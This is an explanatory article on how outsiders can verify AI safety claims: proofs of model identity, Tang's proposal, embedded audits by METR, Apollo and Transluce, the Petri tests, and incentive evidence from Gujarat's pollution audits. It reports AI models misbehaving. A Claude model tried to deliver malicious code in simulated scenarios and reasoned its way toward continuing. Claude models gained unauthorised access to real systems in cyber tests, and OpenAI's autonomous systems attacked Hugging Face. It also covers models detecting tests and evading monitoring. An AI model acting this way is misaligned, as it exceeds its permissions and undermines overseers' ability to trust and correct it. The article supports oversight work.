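Järviniemi and colleagues think the model used a form of motivated reasoning. It gave more invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated than any other model they compared, and all the invalid reasons they found favoured continuing. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

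They also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
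| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it ran into obstacles or expected to, and a more capable model might get past them. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, it reasoned that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet.

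The rates for newer Claude models may be low because Anthropic's training improved, which XenoSpectrum says Anthropic has suggested, or because the models recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations, so maintainers should not count on newer models to leave their projects alone.

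UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access and added monitoring during each run, and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those changes protect outsiders from AISI's own tests, but an open-source project still has to examine every contribution as though its author, human or program, might be hostile.

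### AI as a code auditor

AI models can also help maintainers by finding security flaws before attackers do. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks examining the Firefox browser, which human experts had been examining for two decades, and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of the flaws high severity. In April, Mozilla announced that a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos.

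Somebody has to check what the models report and fix the real flaws. Mozilla has paid security staff, but most projects don't. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. Fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 described real vulnerabilities. By spring Stenberg was seeing far fewer bad reports, but so many good ones that they took up hours of each day. Better AI auditors can therefore increase a maintainer's work, unless the person who runs the auditor also confirms the flaw and supplies a tested fix.

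Security auditors are less useful for alignment code than for a browser. They can often prove a flaw by making the program crash, but a program that computes the KL gradient incorrectly keeps running.

### Hashes, signatures and reproducible builds

Once reviewers have approved a version of the code, users need a way to confirm that they have received that version unaltered.

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single character of the file produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, anyone who downloads the weights can hash their copy and check that the two hashes match.

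An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash, so developers also use digital signatures. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved the file, but it is no evidence that this person is honest. Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer and signed the compromised xz releases, so users who checked the signatures found nothing wrong.

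Many users install a compiled program, which a computer has translated from the source code that programmers wrote. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Outsiders can then compile the program themselves and compare its hash with that of the official copy, which exposes tampering between the source and the finished program.

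Rebuilding xz would have helped only if people had started from the right source. Part of the attack was in the downloadable release archive but not in the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt xz from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor, but comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed an unexplained difference.

For a trained model, the equivalent of a build is the training run, which is much harder to reproduce. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics chips add numbers in varying orders to save time, and over many steps these tiny differences grow into different weights. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training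 somewhat, but a checker would still need similar hardware and enough money to repeat the run. Two people can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they have the same weights, but usually nobody can confirm that the weights came from the published training code.

### When the published code may not be the system in use

Everything so far concerns files that people download. When a company runs a system on its own servers, outsiders see only its output, and the company can publish one version and run another.

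The recommendation code for X is a well-documented example. It ranks posts rather than aligning a model, but checking it poses the same problem. When the company, then called Twitter, first published its code, New York University's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, pointed out that key parameters, model weights and data were missing. Even an honest release can be out of date within weeks. Columbia University's Knight Institute noted that platforms often change the numbers in their ranking formulas, and that Twitter had already updated its file once since the release.

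X published a newer, AI-based version in January 2026, though PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that some parts were redacted. In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code once staff had checked it for security flaws. He also said he would invite third parties to verify that the running system matched the published code, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports.

A much fuller release followed on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes it as production code with the actual ranking weights and the filters used to hide posts. According to the article's title, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that the code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

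Outsiders can now study how X says it ranks posts, but they can't tell from the repository whether X's servers use the same number. The third-party check that Musk promised would settle this, but it would need repeating because X can change its system afterwards.

### Tang's proposal

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, helped with the X release at SpaceXAI's invitation. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) says that publishing only the running weights could have led to fraud-related risks and still wouldn't have established which system the company had released.

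Tang sees the same gap in safety claims about AI models. Before a release, a developer may publish a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and let outsiders test the model. Even if the testing tools are open source, the public can't confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, or that the published test record is complete. The developer could also later sell a different model under the same name.

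Tang holds up proprietary operating systems as a standard to aim for, saying they normally have reproducible builds and a list of components with a hash for each. This is too generous to proprietary systems, because reproducible builds are most advanced in open-source systems such as Debian, and outsiders can't rebuild a proprietary system without its source code. But the comparison does show how little identifying information comes with an AI model.

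Tang proposes three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash for each version of the model it deploys, as part of the model's name. It runs the model in a deterministic mode, in which the same input always gives the same output, so that people can replay a test.
2. The developer runs the official safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can produce a signed statement (an attestation) of what ran there. It keeps an unalterable record of the inputs and complete transcripts.
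3. The developer deposits an identical copy of the model with a third party and commits in advance to when it will become public, for example once public models already exceed it on every risk being tracked. Anyone can then check the old hash and transcripts.

Tang suggests that the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs until that release. These mathematical proofs let other people check, without seeing the weights, that a particular model produced a particular output.

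A hash alone doesn't prove which model is running, because a company could publish the hash of one model while serving another. Replaying a test exposes the switch, but only to someone who has the weights, which the public gets later under Tang's plan. If the company cheated, outsiders might not find out until years after the model was in use. The prospect of exposure could still deter a company that cares about its reputation, provided the release date is fixed. Tang's example of a trigger leaves room for argument, because people can disagree about whether public models have overtaken a private one on every risk.

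A hash of the weights alone would miss changes to the system prompt, which is apparently where the edits that changed Grok's behaviour were made. Conversely, Rosati and colleagues showed that different sets of weights, which would have different hashes, can give exactly the same answers. A useful identity therefore has to include the system prompt, the filters and the text-generation settings as well as the weights. Companies change some of these often, so users would see a long series of identities and would need to know which changes had prompted new safety tests.

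### What proof of identity costs

Tang gives no costs, but published measurements suggest that they differ enormously.

| Method | What an outsider has to trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic replay | Whoever holds the weights and reruns the test | About a third slower |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker and the security of its design | Less than 7% slower for typical requests |
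| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | Up to 15 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model |

SGLang's developers measured the figure for deterministic replay in 2025, using their open-source program for running models. Researchers at Phala Network measured the overhead of trusted execution on Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. The last figure is from zkLLM, a proof system that Sun, Li and Zhang published the same year. All three figures have probably fallen since, but the gap between minutes and a few percent is large enough to affect how people can use the methods.

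At 15 minutes each, proving a million answers a day would keep more than 10,000 machines busy around the clock. A company could afford to prove a random sample instead. Suppose it secretly used a different model for a fraction *f* of requests, and outsiders demanded proof for *n* answers chosen at random after the company had given them. The chance of missing the substitution altogether would be

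$$(1-f)^n$$

If the company switched models for 1% of requests, 100 random checks would miss the switch 37% of the time and 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. The checks work only if the company must commit to its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove. They are also much less effective against a switch that affects only a few chosen users, since a random sample might never include them.

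A developer that publishes an alignment method with open weights can provide a signed hash for every file, a release archive that matches the repository, and a record of the exact versions of the third-party packages the code uses. These measures take almost no effort and let testers establish that they are all examining the same thing. Hosted models need more demanding methods, of which trusted execution currently looks the most practical because it adds little delay. Even a perfect proof of identity would only have confirmed that the model in AISI's test was the real Mythos 5.

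## Independent audit: access, independence and what it has found

Published code and weights let outsiders check what a developer has chosen to release. An independent audit can cover the rest, including models only the company's own staff use, training data and logs, and the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers. An audit should also end in a verdict from named people who have something to lose if they are wrong, whereas someone who reruns a public repository need not reach a conclusion.

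The unpublished part matters because serious problems can arise long before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on a finished model could not have caught an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally before selling them, and the danger then depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, examined this kind of danger in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could not have assessed the companies' internal agents from public repositories.

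Preparing for an audit can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, they found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

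### Levels of access and assurance

People use the word "audit" for work ranging from reading a company's report to spending weeks in its offices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. They reserve the word "audit" for work based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and they want auditors to check the company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

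| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Properties of a particular system, if that information is accurate | Best current practice, and the suggested minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How the company as a whole handles its main risks | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
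| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across systems, staff and procedures | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its model has never tried to evade monitoring during internal use. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the model and read the company's summary of past incidents. At AAL-2, the auditor would look through the logs and interview the people who keep them. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to show that nobody had removed any logs or substituted another model. The proofs of identity described earlier would help rule out a substituted model, but they can't show that the logs are complete.

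The levels differ in breadth as well as depth. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. A model might pass every test while the company leaves its weights poorly protected, or runs an unreleased version without monitoring. They therefore want audits as a whole to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

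The paper's nearly 50 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates models. All three would probably get more work if companies adopted the scheme. That doesn't make the levels wrong. However, no regulator has adopted them as a standard, and nobody licenses AI auditors, so for now auditors who sign off on a false claim mainly risk damage to their reputation. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

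### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the dangers of the models it had as of 15 July. These included Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. In one section, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this argument on eight claims, including that the models probably can't do much covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, and that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic bases the last claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It is less confident in its safeguards, which it rates only "somewhat likely"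 to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being either well aligned or not very capable.

METR disagreed with Anthropic about how much weight each of these reasons deserved. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined only the company's internal version of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

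The reason the July models were judged safe matters more than the verdict itself when assessing the next model. If alignment training had made them safe, it might work again, but if they were safe because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection weakens every time Anthropic trains a more capable model.

The reviewers also read one private document, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

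Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They reviewed only a document, so they had no way to find an incident that Anthropic had left out or failed to notice. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR reports that the review's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. The published criticism suggests that the right to veto did little harm here. But readers can't know how many reviews a company has vetoed, so a veto clause weakens confidence in published reviews generally.

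The terms of METR's reviews have varied a good deal. In autumn 2025, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's pre-release tests of whether a malicious user could fine-tune gpt-oss, an open-weight model, past the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI limited which recommendations were in scope, and METR made 17. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report again with much more access, this time to assess the risk of models automating AI research.

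| METR's review | What METR examined | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, October 2025 | Methods and results of the fine-tuning experiments | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | The internal report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

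METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger becomes serious, so a company can be late to act even if it is right that today's risk is low.

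Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, one written before Anthropic agreed to make changes and one written after, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see where METR changed its assessment in response.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators embedded in the company "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

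Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline to review Anthropic at all if its staff had to meet the legal standard for accountants.

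The reviews are some evidence against this. A reviewer who wanted mainly to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have called its report far from adequate. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors over an unfavorable report, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill. METR's work is useful outside scrutiny, but it doesn't fully meet the definition used here, which requires that an auditor's access not depend on its verdict.

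### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. The company offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training.

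| Assessor | Task | Staff, time and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that its own tests missed | METR sets the priorities within that run |
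| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models in order to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions the team planned to examine: whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. These questions are well suited to an evaluation inside a company, since answering each one requires records that OpenAI doesn't publish.

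Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

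OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosures and cooling-off periods to prevent conflicts of interest. OpenAI also vets the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts and security risks. Vetting is normal for anyone who will handle trade secrets, but it gives the company some say over who examines it.

Transluce takes a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, who can refer it to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, Transluce can go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the same organisation, so no outside body can overrule OpenAI.

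The publication terms are the most restrictive. OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models, which the public has no other means of checking. The committee receives the complete findings.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms for publishing what it learns at OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish something important that an employee tells its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

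OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. It had set out this condition in September in its principles for outside assessors, as *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported. A delay makes sense when assessors find a way around a safeguard, as it does for other security flaws, but much less sense when they find that a model sometimes deceives its users, because people who rely on the model could protect themselves if they knew.

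Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is in an awkward position to judge a possible buyer impartially.

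### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Several researchers told reporters that this was much less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders have missed. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with a serious worry from speaking up.

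Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers in October. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, an account they dispute.

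OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

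Both descriptions can be accurate, since access can be deep but narrow. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Whether narrow access is enough depends on the claim. Six weeks with a set of internal tests may be plenty for judging those tests, but an auditor needs to search widely to conclude that OpenAI's models have never tried to subvert oversight.

Apollo has since run into this difficulty. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, OpenAI regarded the job as limited to "one part of one model's training". This is far narrower than the four areas Apollo had announced, and Nightingale's researchers thought it might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The public knows about the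 dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Without that right, readers could easily mistake a report on a small part of one training run for a report on OpenAI's models in general.

### Petri and control of the test

An auditor with access to a company still needs tests to run. Auditors can use Petri, a set of open-source alignment tests that Anthropic launched in October 2025, to check any large language model for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to help with harmful requests.

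Petri uses an "auditor" model to test a target model. In each scenario, the auditor plays the user and simulates the surroundings, and it can follow up on the target's responses. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Researchers can run many scenarios this way in the time it would take them to write and read a few by hand.

The judge's scores need checking, particularly when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains deception, and the judge flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. Only about 8% of the flagged transcripts would contain deception, so someone has to read them before anyone reports a total.

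Another weakness is that models often detect that they are being tested. Petri's third version has an optional add-on, Dish, which should make the results more realistic by running the tests with a model's real system prompt and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Outsiders often don't have these, so the company's staff are better placed to use Dish than independent researchers are. The new version also separates the auditor from the target, which makes each easier to change, and works with Bloom, a companion tool for examining a single behaviour in depth.

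Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it was evaluating its own models with its own tool. It has now handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. The stated aim is to keep the tool independent of any AI company so that people across the industry will see its results as neutral.

Since the transfer, Anthropic can no longer decide alone to drop a scenario in which Claude does badly, and competitors have less reason to suspect that the test favours Claude. But when Anthropic runs Petri on an unreleased Claude model, it still chooses the scenarios, the auditor, the judge and the results to publish. If the judge is also a Claude model, it may share the target's blind spots. Anthropic also didn't say in its announcement who funds Meridian, which matters if the money comes from companies whose models Petri tests.

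Results are more independent when someone other than the tool's developer runs it. The UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and it could choose its own scenarios and report what it found. Because Petri is public, outsiders can also repeat a published test on any model they can access. But developers can study the public scenarios, and a model trained on similar scenarios could do well on them without behaving better elsewhere. Auditors should therefore keep some scenarios private.

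### A field experiment on auditors' incentives

The disputes over METR and OpenAI are about who chooses the auditors, who pays them and who can end their access. The experimental evidence on how much the first two matter is good, but it comes from audits of factory pollution.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant picked and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported honestly could lose the customer. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

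Under the new system, plants could no longer pick their auditors, who were assigned at random. The auditors' fees came from a central pool at a rate fixed in advance. A second team repeated some of the measurements, so auditors knew a false reading might be caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The other plants stayed on the old system.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then cut pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

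Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so a few dishonest people probably don't explain the false reports. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI too, because an AI company that can choose its assessors has the same reason to prefer lenient ones. A central fund could pay AI auditors, and a second team could recheck a random sample of their work. If the team rechecked one finding in five, an auditor who had falsified ten would have about an 11% chance of escaping detection (0.8¹⁰). Brundage and colleagues similarly propose standard terms to stop companies from seeking out favourable auditors, and alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits.

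In AI, however, auditors may be under more pressure from their need for access than from money. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but it needs OpenAI's permission to see anything and hopes to return for a more complete assessment in early 2027. Access plays much the same role here as the fee did in Gujarat. AI companies can mostly turn auditors away, which Gujarat's plants could not do, so central payment would do little to reduce this pressure unless somebody also guaranteed access, most likely by law.

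Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many firms that could take the same standard measurements. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and few groups can audit them. Those groups also have different skills, so a lottery might send interpretability researchers to review a company's security. A more practical version would have an outside body choose from the qualified groups and replace them every few years.

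AI audits differ most from Gujarat's pollution audits in what can be measured. In Gujarat, a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. There is no agreed way to measure misalignment and no limit to compare a result with, so two honest auditors can disagree and neither can prove the other wrong. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, which gave plants a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. Better incentives for AI auditors might produce more truthful reports without changing what companies do.

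### What a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often a false claim would also pass. Suppose a reader is 60% confident that a safeguard works as its authors claim. If a true claim passes a test with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*, Bayes' rule gives the reader's confidence after a pass:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.6a}{0.6a+0.4b}$$

Authors tend to test under conditions their method can handle, and they usually keep working on it until it passes. If their test therefore passes 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a pass raises a reader's confidence from 60% to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.24), or about 70%. If a stricter outside test passes 90% of true claims but only 15% of false ones, a pass raises confidence from 60% to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06), or 90%.

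| Test | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' test | 95% | 60% | 70% | 16% |
| Stricter outside test | 90% | 15% | 90% | 15% |

With these numbers, a failed test counts about equally against a method no matter who ran it. Readers can believe authors who report that their own method failed, so outsiders are needed to check the passes.

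If the safeguard passes both tests, the reader's confidence rises to about 93%, provided the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. Rerunning the authors' own prompts would not meet that condition.

The terms of an audit affect these numbers. If a company narrows the scope so much that 40% of false claims would pass instead of 15%, a pass should raise the reader's confidence to only 77%. Shopping for auditors also makes a pass weaker evidence. Suppose a company hires three teams, each as strict as the one in the table, and publishes only a favourable report. At least one of the three would pass a false claim 39% of the time, so the reader's confidence should rise to about 80%, not 90%. A public register would prevent this if companies had to list each audit in it before the work began.

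Gujarat's old system shows that passing an audit can be weak evidence of compliance. According to the researchers' measurements, 41% of the plants met the particulate limit, but auditors passed 93%. Even if every compliant plant passed, only 44% of the plants that passed would have been compliant (0.41/0.93), barely more than the 41% of all plants.

Nobody has good estimates of *a* and *b* for alignment audits. Researchers could get them by using model organisms, because the people who build one know the right answer. In Anthropic's auditing game, one team in four failed to find the hidden objective, which would put *b* at roughly 25% and a pass at 84%. Four teams are far too few for a reliable figure, and the teams knew there might be something to find. To estimate *a*, researchers would also have to give auditors some models with nothing wrong and measure how often they raise false alarms.

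### Cost, delay, leaks and false reassurance

Deep audits use a lot of scarce labour. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months to study one company, and it may not produce an answer. If auditors stay independent by refusing money from the companies they audit, somebody else has to pay them. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow fast without a drop in quality, which will be difficult while the companies are hiring people with the same skills.

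An alignment method with public code and weights rarely needs an independent audit. Other teams only had to download tamper-resistant models to expose their weaknesses. It makes sense to reserve audits for claims that depend on something private.

Audits also take time, and AI companies change their models often. METR's October review appeared 97 days after Anthropic had fixed the list of models to assess. By then, Anthropic had released newer ones. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated checks would monitor the parts that change quickly, and people would periodically review slower-changing matters such as how the company makes decisions.

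Waiting for an audit before every release would delay a company's corrections as well as its new features. Auditing during training, as METR is meant to do at OpenAI, reduces that delay and catches problems while they are still easy to fix.

Each outsider with access to unreleased models or training code could leak them or have their passwords stolen. OpenAI limits this risk by having assessors work in its offices on its own machines. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it, though the auditor would then have to trust that system. Companies already share secrets with accountants and with the security firms they hire to test their network defences, so confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse auditors access instead of setting careful terms for it.

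Outside testing can itself cause accidents. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error left it connected to the open internet. The AI Security Institute's tests went wrong in a related way. Auditors who give dangerous tasks to capable models need the same containment they would demand from the developer.

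False reassurance may be the most serious risk of auditing, because a bad audit can leave people worse off than none. In Gujarat, the regulator had paperwork showing that almost every plant was clean. An AI company could likewise announce that METR agrees its models pose a low risk. That would be true of the July models but would leave out METR's reason. Brundage and colleagues want every report to follow a standard structure that gives the scope, level of assurance and reasoning along with the conclusion. Customers and officials who have only a press release should ask for the audit report and check which models the auditors examined and what the company refused to show them.
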